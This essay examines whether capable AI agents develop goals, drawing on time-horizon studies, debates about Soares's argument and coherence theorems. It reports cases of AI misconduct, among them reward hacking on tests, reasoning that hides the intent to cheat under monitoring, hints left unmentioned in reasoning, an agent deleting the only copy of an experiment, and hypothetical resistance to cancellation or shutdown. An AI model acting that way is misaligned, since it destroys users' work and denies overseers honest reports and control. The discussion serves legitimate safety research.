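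In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a very simple model fitted these results reasonably well. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

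He inferred that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak. In the worked example, the chance of a fatal mistake stays constant from step to step for any given value of r, so a system that recovers from 99% of its mistakes and one that recovers from none both have a half-life.

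The results looked different for people, who completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same curve.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted curves in which the rate could rise or fall during a task, with a parameter k that is below 1 when the rate falls. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. Ord noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. They had managed longer tasks because their failure rate was lower throughout, so the falling rate may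 not show that agents recover or learn to deal with a task as they get further into it.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't show even that the failure rate falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, half of the tasks at every length might carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk. Among short tasks, average success would then fall by about 5.5% for each extra minute. Among very long ones it would fall by only about 1%, because nearly all the remaining successes would be on the easier half. The agents would seem less likely to fail as a task went on, even though the risk was constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

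Zhao learns more by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two successes in a row at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate falls as a task goes on, starting twice is riskier than continuing, so the equivalent single task should be longer than two hours. For the strongest models in METR's two data releases, the median estimates put the equivalent single task at only about 1.3 or 1.4 times the length of the original. If anything, this suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

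The estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, such as that repeated attempts are independent. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed attempting. A rising rate might also mean only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them.

These disputes matter to forecasters, who want to know how an agent will do on much longer tasks, but they matter less to Soares's argument. Even a perfectly measured failure rate would give us only the product of q and 1 − r, so someone would still have to read what the agents did to separate mistakes from recoveries.

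### Mistakes and recoveries inside a run

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In 12 of the GPT-4 runs, the main problem was that the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, much as some of Fabre's wasps did. This was the main problem in only 2 of the o1 runs. The researchers list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons, along with greater reliability and better logical reasoning and tool use.

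By contrast, the number of runs that failed because the model gave up too early rose from 8 to 16. The comparison is slightly unfair to o1, which succeeded at more tasks and so failed at harder ones. But half of o1's failures came from a lack of persistence. A model can evidently become more flexible without becoming equally persistent, and Soares's argument requires both.

A more recent study allows a direct comparison of the two routes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and worked across several applications. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help, often within a few steps.

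On the desktop and browser tasks, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs, or 1.9 per run, and recovered from 46% of them. Agents built on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 errors in 339 runs, or 1.0 per run, and recovered from 66%. The number of unrecovered errors per run fell by about two thirds. Fewer errors alone would have reduced it by 48%, and better recovery alone by 37%.

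Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, but only 21% of those in which they recovered from none and 18% of those in which they recovered from some but not all. This fits the idea that a single unrecovered error often makes a run fail, though easier tasks probably also produce errors that are easier to fix.

Weak models do much worse. In preliminary tests for *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one set of tasks and 96% on another. It recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps.

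However, a stronger model can fix a smaller share of its mistakes than a weaker one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which three models tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, the weakest, was right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest was right 94% of the time but fixed only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are deeper and harder to correct. So q and r are not independent, and ranking the models by r alone would wrongly put GPT-3.5 above the strongest model. Ignoring any right answers that became wrong during revision, GPT-3.5 would be left with about 25% wrong answers and the strongest model with 5%.

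The environment also strongly affects recovery. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

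The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message showed them that something was wrong. On the computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no such feedback to guide a repair. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, an agent caught its own mistake in only about one in seven runs.

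A tendency to correct course is still a behavioural want even if it depends on feedback, as a thermostat depends on its thermometer. But the want covers only the obstacles that the feedback reveals, and whoever wrote the tests deserves part of the credit for r. Developers can also build recovery outside the model. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved copies of an agent's working environment during the task, so that it could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised the success rate.

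Recovery isn't always welcome, either. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It made room by clearing the largest directory it could find, which contained the only copy of a long-running experiment, and its run still counted as solved.

These studies support a moderate version of Soares's argument. Agents that finish longer tasks recover more, and recovery is a substantial part of why they finish them. But they recover unevenly and often fail to notice that anything is wrong. In the one comparison that separates recovering from making fewer mistakes, making fewer mistakes helped at least as much.

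### Stories written by a fixed procedure

Christiano's point about foreshadowing, that a writer can settle the later event first, extends to the whole series of novels. A writer could summarize every book, list the twists, choose two earlier chapters in which to plant clues to each twist, and then write the chapters one at a time, consulting the summaries and the list. A scaffold could follow this fixed procedure by making a separate call to a language model for each chapter, and the model would not need to pursue anything beyond that chapter.

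This is a good objection to the example. A novelist controls almost everything that happens in the novel, so most of what can go wrong is the novelist's own error. A novelist who makes few errors can therefore succeed without being good at recovering from them. Foreshadowing takes many pages, but outside events do very little to disrupt it.

The books might not be very good, since the writer may realise halfway through that a character would never do what the summary requires. One could add a final step, such as rereading the draft and revising it until every clue contributes to the solution. The procedure would then correct its course towards an outcome, and by Soares's definition the process as a whole would want that outcome, roughly as a thermostat wants a certain temperature. He could fairly count this as a want, but it would be a very narrow one and no reason to expect trouble from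 the system in other respects.

The objection is much weaker against Soares's other example, large engineering projects of a new kind. Engineers can write procedures for the faults they expect. For a fault that nobody has imagined, the procedure would have to include an instruction such as "find out what went wrong and fix it", and following that instruction takes the skill Soares describes. Someone could still deny that one system needs the whole skill, because people could, for instance, ask an oracle what to do at each step and carry out its answers themselves.

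### The driver's map and human evolution

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement on wanting, Soares and Yudkowsky explain why training would produce this skill by comparing a driver who memorises a list of turns with one who learns a street map. Only the second driver can work out new routes.

A town with 100 addresses has 9,900 possible trips from one address to another. A driver who relies on lists of directions needs one for each trip, and a single closed road may spoil hundreds of them. One map covers every trip and makes it easy to find a way around the closure. Training that rewards arriving, across many trips and closures, will therefore tend to favour something like a map over something like a list.

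This is a good argument that dealing with unforeseen obstacles takes general knowledge and the ability to plan. It shows that a map is more efficient than lists of directions, but not that a map is necessary. A system with an enormous memory could get by with lists for longer than a person could, as long as the roads stayed open.

The analogy is a poor argument that the driver has to want anything in particular, since a map doesn't come with a destination. A taxi driver who knows the streets very well will go wherever the passenger asks. Soares and Yudkowsky's fuller description of a planner includes a part that evaluates outcomes, and any planner needs some way to tell whether a route leads to the right place. But the analogy doesn't require the right place to be the same on every trip.

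Soares also appeals to human evolution. People have wants, and they keep finding new ways to satisfy them when circumstances change, for example when hunters have wiped out an animal they used to eat. He thinks it is no accident that evolution produced this method, because returning to a target despite obstacles is a basic part of reaching it. According to the supplement, planning must also have been useful long before it reached the human level. A bigger brain uses more energy, so a mouse's brain would otherwise have stayed as small as a spider's.

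This shows that wanting is an effective way to get through an unpredictable life, and that a process that selects only for results can produce it, but not that wanting is the only way. Soares and Yudkowsky guess that a spider building its web follows something much closer to a fixed recipe than a beaver repairing a leaking dam does. This works well enough for spiders because one web is much like another.

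Animals also differ from AI systems in that nobody gives them instructions. An animal that could hunt well but waited to be told to would starve, so animals had to evolve goals along with skills. An AI system gets its tasks from its users, so a developer can train the skills and leave the goals to the users. Evolution is therefore fairly good evidence that capable systems will have behavioural wants while they work, but much weaker evidence that they will have standing wants.

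### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

One might object that success at long tasks shows only that a system *can* pursue a goal, and that Soares mistakes this ability for a want. A locksmith, for example, may be able to open every door in the street without wanting to open any of them.

The objection fails if it is about what a system does during a task. By Soares's definition, an agent that keeps finding new ways to fix a program until its tests pass wants them to pass, even though a user set the goal. A locksmith halfway through opening a door for a customer wants the door open in the same sense.

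The objection is much stronger if it is about what remains when the task is over. The ability to overcome obstacles may well remain, but the goal doesn't have to. Soares moves quickly from describing an ability, that of a system that has become a "generalized obstacle-surmounting engine", to supposing that the system will resist being shut down. To resist, it would also need to have a goal at the time, and the shutdown would have to fall within that goal's scope. The argument from long tasks doesn't establish either of these conditions.

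A defender of Soares could reasonably reply that an agent that dropped its task whenever anything suggested a different one would never finish a long project. While it works, it will come across web pages, error messages and emails that contain instructions, and it has to ignore most of them. Training for long tasks therefore has to make agents resist some attempts to redirect them. It also has to leave them willing to accept a new instruction from the right person, and developers could get this balance wrong. But this risk depends on how they train the system and doesn't follow from the meaning of "long task".

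A system may also have more than one want. Byrnes observed in his review that an AI could want both to achieve a distant goal and to act with integrity, and that the second want could win when the two conflict, as it can in people. A builder determined to finish a house may work around bad weather and late deliveries for months, but still stop when the owner cancels the job. The job required overcoming those delays, but not the owner's decision. The success rates in METR's data likewise come from tasks that nobody tried to cancel, so they don't show what the same agents would do if someone did.

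## Whether the want lies in the model, its instructions or the whole system

An agent like AutoGPT combined a language model, a typed goal and a scaffold. Soares defines a want by what a system does, and he leaves open which of these parts make up the system. A user can replace the want in seconds if it comes from the typed goal, but if it comes from the model's training, perhaps nobody knows exactly what it is. Changing it would then probably take more training.

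### The X and Y test

Christiano's test is to ask the same model a different question. Suppose a hospital asks a system which staff rota would shorten waiting times the most, and then which would save the most money. If both answers are equally good, the system is skilled at finding means to an end, but the hospital has no reason to think it wants shorter waits. A system that wanted shorter waits might answer the second question with a rota that gave up some of the savings to keep waits short. The test is for standing wants, since a task want would disappear with the first question.

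The test covers only outcomes that someone thinks to ask about. The hospital's system might be impartial between waits and savings but still favour rotas that make the hospital more dependent on its software. An experimenter could look for the same bias across answers to many questions. But a small bias would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, and a system that recognised the test might hide its bias.

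One commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* wrote that a system could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, because its goal might only be to answer Christiano's question. Another replied that this changed the subject, since Soares accepts that a system can pursue X without wanting Y, and the dispute was about whether it can do so without wanting anything at all. The second commenter also argued that people answer questions because doing so serves their other goals, and that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. This analogy is weak because people need some reason to answer, whereas developers can train a model to answer directly.

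### Why an oracle cannot plan everything in advance

If a system can be good at finding ways to reach a goal without wanting that goal, people could perhaps build an oracle, ask it for a complete plan and carry out the plan themselves. Soares discussed this idea in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about why so many routes to difficult goals seem to involve goal-directed behaviour. One speaker in the dialogue imagines a list of all the plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, and claims that most of the workable ones involve acquiring resources and pursuing outcomes flexibly.

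Soares answered that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out such a plan beforehand. A research plan would have to specify what to do after every possible result of every experiment. For a project of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, a complete plan would have to include one first experiment, three possible second experiments, nine possible third experiments and so on, which comes to about 1.7 billion choices. The project will use only 20 of them, and a scientist who reads each result before deciding what to do next never has to consider the rest.

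A surprising result may force researchers to rethink what they are studying. Besides the memory problem, an oracle that planned for every result would have to do this rethinking even for discoveries that never happen. Soares therefore described a reasoner, something that works through results as they arrive, as a way to compress a plan.

He concluded that an oracle asked for a plan of this kind can give only four sorts of output. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time and memory, and either answer is practically useless. It can produce a plan that includes running a reasoner, which people then have to make safe. Or it can ask for continual observations and return one action at a time, often an action that nobody can interpret. People then have to make the oracle itself safe, and calling it an oracle gives them false comfort.

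The third output would be hard to produce because the oracle would have to specify a working mind. Soares thought it would be even harder to specify one whose goals people could identify from its design. He expected the first capable reasoner to come from a system that had learned by acting in many environments, and such a system's goals might be hard to identify or to separate from the rest of it.

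Soares illustrated the argument with chess. No program can tell a player at the start of a game which moves to play, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies and there are far too many possible games to list. The program needs to be given each new position. Several commenters wondered whether a book could replace the program, and whether the best possible book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. It might list general rules, such as capturing towards the centre of the board, but the beginner would still have to notice the captures and decide what to do when two rules conflicted.

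Another suggestion was to fill the book with lines of play that leave the opponent little choice. One commenter calculated that if each move in a 40-move line is 98% forced, the whole line will go as expected only about 45% of the time. An opponent who suspected the trick could also make the book useless by playing an unusual move early on. Someone who could predict Carlsen perfectly, however, would need only half a page, for a single list of moves.

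The exchange shows that Soares's argument depends on how many events the planner can't predict, because the length of an advance plan grows with that number and depends much less on the number of steps. Soares allowed that a huge amount of rapid trial and error might find a cure for cancer without a reasoner, but he knew of no comparably easy-looking way to protect the world from dangerous AI.

Chess also counts against him in one respect. A chess program that people consult at every move is an oracle of the fourth sort, and nobody has had to make it safe. It can only name chess moves, while an oracle that directed medical research could recommend almost anything, and people would act on its recommendations. So continual consultation doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, though it does prevent people from checking the whole plan before it starts.

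### Asking for one good action at a time

A reply in the 2023 thread, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accepted the idea of consulting a model continually but denied that this led to Soares's conclusion. People can ask the model at each point which action would be best for X. To Greenblatt, asking many times as events unfold didn't seem very different from asking once. The model might want the distant outcome, but it might equally want to give a good response now.

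Which of these it wants would depend on training, and Greenblatt described a kind of training that he thought would favour the second. In it, a developer who wants an AI to pursue an objective over six months has a person review each hour of its work and rate its actions by how good they seem for the long-term objective. At 40 hours a week, this yields about 1,040 ratings, while training on the final result would yield one score after six months. Greenblatt pointed out that training based mostly on long-run results is very expensive even when those results take only two hours.

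The two methods reward different behaviour. Suppose the project's owner is likely to cancel it in the fifth month. A model scored on the final result would do better if it prevented the cancellation. A model rated separately for each hour would gain nothing in the first month from trying to prevent it, unless the reviewer approved of the attempt. This holds only if developers reinforce each hour's actions according to that hour's rating. If they reinforced whatever behaviour led to the highest total over all 1,040 hours, the model would gain from keeping the project going because the ratings would continue.

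Greenblatt thought that a model trained on separate ratings would be far less likely to want long-term outcomes. It would be more likely to want to take actions that the reviewer will *think* lead to good results, or something else that accompanies high ratings. Such a model could still do harm. It might hide a mistake until the hour is over, or prefer work that looks impressive to work that is useful, but it would have much less reason to scheme over months.

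One gap in the argument is that the reviewers rate actions by their value to the long-term objective, so a model that cared about the objective itself would also usually earn high ratings. Christiano's own view, that models are likely to want reward or something consistently correlated with it, leaves this possibility open. To test it, an experimenter would have to look at cases where the ratings don't match an action's value to the objective, such as a dull but essential safety check that reviewers tend to undervalue.

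The other gap is in performance, because a reviewer will mark down a brilliant action that looks pointless, so the model may never learn to take it. Greenblatt admitted that systems aiming only at local approval might be far less effective. He thought it unclear whether they would be, and that was enough for his argument, which opposed only the claim that a capable system of this kind would be contradictory or extremely surprising. Proposals to build capable AI without goals of its own raise the same question of how much effectiveness would be lost.

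### Companies and their employees

Greenblatt argued more generally that a system can achieve a long-run goal even if the parts that do the work don't want any long-run goal, and he thought this was common in corporations. A car company may take six years to bring out a new model, while a technician who tests its door seals may only want to finish the week's tests.

Another commenter answered that any such corporation would still contain wants. Employees want to satisfy their managers, who want to satisfy their own managers, and the company's incentives keep these wants roughly aligned. Greenblatt agreed that the employees want something but doubted that it has to be a long-term want. He thought that a want's time horizon matters a lot for how dangerous it is.

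Both were partly right. The commenter's answer defends Soares's claim as literally worded, since the technician who fetches a spare part to finish the tests has a behavioural want. It doesn't show that the technician would fight to save the car if the company dropped it. Greenblatt compared a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting it towards a longer-term outcome. But this use of the analogy obscures its limit, which is that somebody at the car company, perhaps its chief executive, usually does care how the project turns out in six years and notices when the weekly tasks no longer add up to a car. If people supply the manager's judgment, the long-run want is theirs, but if another AI supplies it, we still have to ask what that AI wants.

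### Where to draw the boundary

People can therefore judge a system differently without any change in how it works. A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of a calculator inside a larger machine that pursues some goal in the world. People who consider only the calculator will call it a tool, but they wouldn't say the same of the whole machine.

The same is true of a language model in a scaffold, and Christiano's test gives a different result for each boundary.

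| What the observer treats as the system | What happens when someone wants Y instead of X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | It answers the question about Y just as well | No sign of a want for X |
| The model, a prompt to achieve X, and a scaffold | It keeps pursuing X until someone rewrites the prompt | A task want for X |
| All of these and the user who writes the prompts | It switches to Y when the user does | The want for X was the user's |

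Christiano was thinking mainly of the model, whereas Soares's claim is about whatever completes the long task, which is usually the second of these systems.

This difference in boundaries explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether the second system is dangerous. An agent pursuing X can still harm people even if the same model could have pursued Y. One commenter, describing this in terms of simulation, argued that a language model is less like an agent than like a material for making agents. A prompt for Y would produce a different agent, but the one that the prompt for X produced may still have strong wants and the ability to act on them.

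*Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* illustrates the idea with a story in which a language model with no goals of its own plays the part of a helpful agent and writes a program that calls a language model. It can do this without having become an agent internally, because it only has to recognise that a helpful agent in its place would know about such a tool and use it. The program is crude, and its command for calling the model is a realistic guess, because the model can't know how it is being run. Still, the story shows how a goal-pursuing system could form around a model that would pass Christiano's test.

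An oracle is not an agent just because people act on its answers. In a separate discussion of oracles, a commenter argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. An honest weather forecast changes what people do, but nobody chose its content for that purpose, and the outcome changes if people respond differently. The commenter considered a scaffold that keeps feeding results back to the model much more worrying than an oracle that provides a plan, and thought such a scaffold could produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning on long tasks can.

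A participant in the 2023 thread described how a whole system could gradually become dangerously good at getting its way, even though nobody had trained a network with goals about the outside world. In this scenario, developers want their agents to finish harder tasks, so they repeatedly give the system more freedom to remove obstacles. The participant was trying to state the opposing case fairly and didn't expect this to happen, because developers would also find useful and safer ways to build such systems.

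### Wants that people can set and read

Greenblatt gave two reasons to think that the agents of 2023 lacked the kind of want that matters for risk. People had written the agents' prompts and scaffolds by hand and understood why they worked. People could also read the agents' intermediate goals in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The language model, the part that nobody understood, wasn't what made the agents persist, so there was little reason to expect it to carry a hidden objective into new situations.

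Kokotajlo agreed that an agent would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and people could read its thoughts, but he said it would still want things. He pointed out that the title of Soares's post refers only to wanting, not to wants that are hidden or beyond control. He added that he and Soares both thought the outlook would be fairly good if developers could keep an AI's reasoning visible and honest up to human-level ability and beyond. His own research was about what happens when developers can't do this, for instance when a model starts using euphemisms while it considers whether its goals differ from theirs.

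Greenblatt didn't accept that this was only a misunderstanding. He argued that it would matter that people had engineered the part of the system that directs it towards a goal, even if nobody could read the reasoning, and he thought this contradicted what Soares had written. He was right that it matters, but it contradicts Soares only if "wants" in the post means wants located in the model, which the post doesn't say. Kokotajlo's reading of the definition is better, but Greenblatt's two reasons are more informative than the definition about which systems people should fear.

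Neither of them expected those reasons to hold under all kinds of training. Greenblatt wrote that the reassurance would disappear if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from it rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Kokotajlo agreed that heavy reinforcement learning made it doubtful that wants would stay as transparent and controllable as they were. Another commenter thought developers would find the gains in power too tempting to resist.

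### From prompting to reinforcement learning

By early 2025, developers were doing much of what Greenblatt had described. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that had learned to predict text to solve problems with checkable answers. It gave one version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning to imitate first. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to reconsider its earlier steps, although nobody had written a scaffold specifying when it should.

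Its reasoning also became harder to read, partly because it mixed languages. When DeepSeek-AI trained the main R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

An observer who reads a model's reasoning can also miss what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These hints were about exam answers, so the result doesn't show that either model was concealing a goal.

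Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a more worrying case at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it would. A second model that read this reasoning was good at detecting the cheating. But when the researchers also penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned, under enough of this pressure, to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

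Reinforcement learning had therefore weakened both of Greenblatt's reasons by 2025, though not equally. Much of a reasoning model's persistence now came from training that no one had designed step by step, rather than from a hand-written scaffold. The written reasoning remained useful as long as developers didn't train the model to make it look innocent. Users could also still change the task. A model that had learned to persist on mathematics problems would work just as hard on the next problem they gave it, so it would still pass Christiano's test in ordinary cases. The programming model's cheating is harder to classify, because every user who asked for a working program got a system that was also trying to pass the tests.

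## What theorems about rational choice show about capable systems

The argument from long tasks infers wants from the ability to overcome obstacles. A second argument, older and more mathematical, infers them from the avoidance of waste. It would apply to a capable system whether or not its tasks were long:

1. A sufficiently capable system will not predictably waste things it values.
2. Anything that avoids such waste acts as though it were maximising expected utility.
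3. Anything that maximises expected utility has goals.
4. A sufficiently capable system therefore has goals.

This is usually known as the coherence argument, because preferences are "coherent" if they fit together well enough to prevent this kind of waste.

### Expected utility and money pumps

Here an agent's utility function gives higher scores to the outcomes it prefers. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each one is:

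EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Yudkowsky's introduction to the subject, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), uses fruit as an example. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade your apple for a coin toss that gets you one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and keeping the apple is worth 1, so you should accept.

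A diner might prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of onion would have to be higher than itself. The diner will also lose money if he pays a cent each time to swap his slice for one he likes better. Starting with mushroom, he pays one cent for pineapple, another for onion and a third for mushroom, so he ends up with the slice he started with and three cents less. After a thousand rounds he has lost $30.

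Philosophers call this a money pump. The diner followed a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy (keeping the first slice) would have been better in some respect he cares about and worse in none.

The inconsistency can be less obvious. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. Each trade might seem reasonable by itself, but she ends up with one orange and only five apples because she valued oranges at a different rate each time.

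### What Yudkowsky's argument assumes

Yudkowsky says these cases belong to a large family of "coherence theorems", each linking a kind of self-defeating behaviour to a kind of incoherence. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful AI still wasted something, people might not be able to spot it, so the AI would look coherent to us.

His example of a hospital administrator helps show what this does and doesn't establish. The administrator, Robert, has $100 million to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million to save one life but turns down a chance to save three for $100,000, he could have saved more lives with the same money. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act roughly as though he had set one price for a life, perhaps $500,000. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and his choices may be consistent with both $510,000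 and $590,000.

The example assumes from the start that Robert wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic alone doesn't prove this. The diner could escape the money pump by adopting any of the six consistent rankings of the three toppings, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. So it is a good argument about how a system that already has wants must trade them off, but a much worse argument that a capable system must have wants, since the first premise already refers to things the system values.

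### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the third premise is false, because every possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For any system, one such function assigns a utility of 1 to the histories produced by what the system would do in every situation, and 0 to all others.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right ten times, following a fixed list of random digits. There are 1,024 possible sequences of twitches. If the sequence the robot produces has a utility of 1 and the other 1,023 have a utility of 0, the robot is a perfect utility maximiser, but it would be odd to say that it has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that he overlooks an important connection between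 coherence and goals.

The same construction applies to the diner. If he most prefers the history in which he pays three cents and gets his mushroom slice back, he hasn't wasted anything. As we saw earlier, measures of goal-directedness have the same problem when the observer lets the goal refer to the system's own actions.

The third premise is meaningful only if we restrict what utility can depend on. If utility could depend only on results, such as which slice and how much money the diner ends up with, and more money were better, the three swaps would be a mistake. But this restriction is too strict for many sensible agents. Someone who would rather lose a game than cheat cares about how the result came about, so she may value two identical final scores very differently. A suitable restriction would have to allow preferences like hers and still rule out the twitching robot's, and the theorems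 don't supply one.

By definition, a capable system doesn't need to have a goal. Shah imagined a system that could predict the effects of its actions very well but didn't use those predictions to choose what to do. He agreed that nobody would build it, but he argued that this is a fact about the people who build AI and that we can't derive it from the mathematics of rational choice.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that if developers score a system on its results, going round in circles will earn a low score, and training will tend to eliminate it. This is a good reply, and it probably applies to much of current reinforcement learning. But the reason to expect goals is then that developers reward outcomes, and the theorems only describe what the resulting goals will look like. With a different kind of reward, such as Greenblatt's hourly ratings, training would favour different preferences.

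Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She thinks coherence arguments give some reason to expect systems to be goal-directed, even if the arguments don't strictly imply this. This is plausible for a system that already cares about some outcomes and can change its own habits, since it would have a reason to drop wasteful ones. A system that doesn't care about any outcome would have no such reason.

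Even where the pressure exists, it may only make a system coherent within one task. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing system to exchange the office's desks for tables, at a cost of $50. The next day a new manager asks it to change them back, for another $50. The company now has the same desks and $100 less. The system may have done both jobs as cheaply as possible, and the only inconsistency was between the managers' instructions. To have its own reason to object, the system would need to care about the company's money from one instruction to the next. Its efficiency at each job doesn't imply that it has this standing want.

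### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the second premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that none of the theorems people cite in support of it shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities. An agent's preferences fit some utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

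- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

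This theorem does not concern waste. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his introduction, describes two classes of result. Some link incoherent choices to dominated strategies, while others, like this one, only match coherent preferences to a mathematical structure. Thornley considers the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity.

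Thornley concentrates on completeness, which is less trivial than it may look. An agent facing two options has to do something, but it can lack a preference between them in two different ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't say whether you prefer a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not give you a preference. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

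No utility function can describe a gap of this kind. If you have no preference between the album and the egg, or between the album and the egg plus a dollar, then all three must have the same utility. But you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so its utility must also be higher.

A gap in your preferences seems to expose you to a money pump. You start with an egg and a dollar, and someone offers you an album for both. You have no preference, so you might accept. They then offer to trade the egg back for the album but keep the dollar. You might accept again, and you would end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less.

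Thornley proposes never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. After giving up the egg plus a dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against any of your preferences, because you never preferred the egg to the album. He proves that the policy always works this way if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. So an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without maximising expected utility.

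Thornley's agent has no consistent utilities for the egg and the album themselves. This is compatible with Shah's result that anything maximises some utility function, because Shah allows utility to depend on the whole history of offers and refusals. A function of that history that fits the agent's choices is easy to construct, but it is as uninformative as the one for the twitching robot.

Some replies to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* concern its title. There are plenty of coherence theorems on a looser definition, which counts any result that links some form of self-defeating behaviour to some form of incoherence. One commenter also thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and had to consider other ways of establishing the conclusion.

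One such way is to look at missed gains instead of certain losses. Imagine a town council that has a preferential gap between parks and libraries. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it receives. If the coin lands heads, the council can give up one park for three libraries, and if it lands tails, one library for three parks. If the council refuses both offers because it can't say that either is an improvement, it misses an average gain of one park and one library. To take every opportunity of this sort, the council has to trade parks for libraries at a consistent rate, much as Robert does with dollars and lives.

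This reply is better, but it applies only if the council considers the offers together, in advance, and cares about averages. It also allows any exchange rate within a wide range, so the council could let the voters set the rate and change it after the next election.

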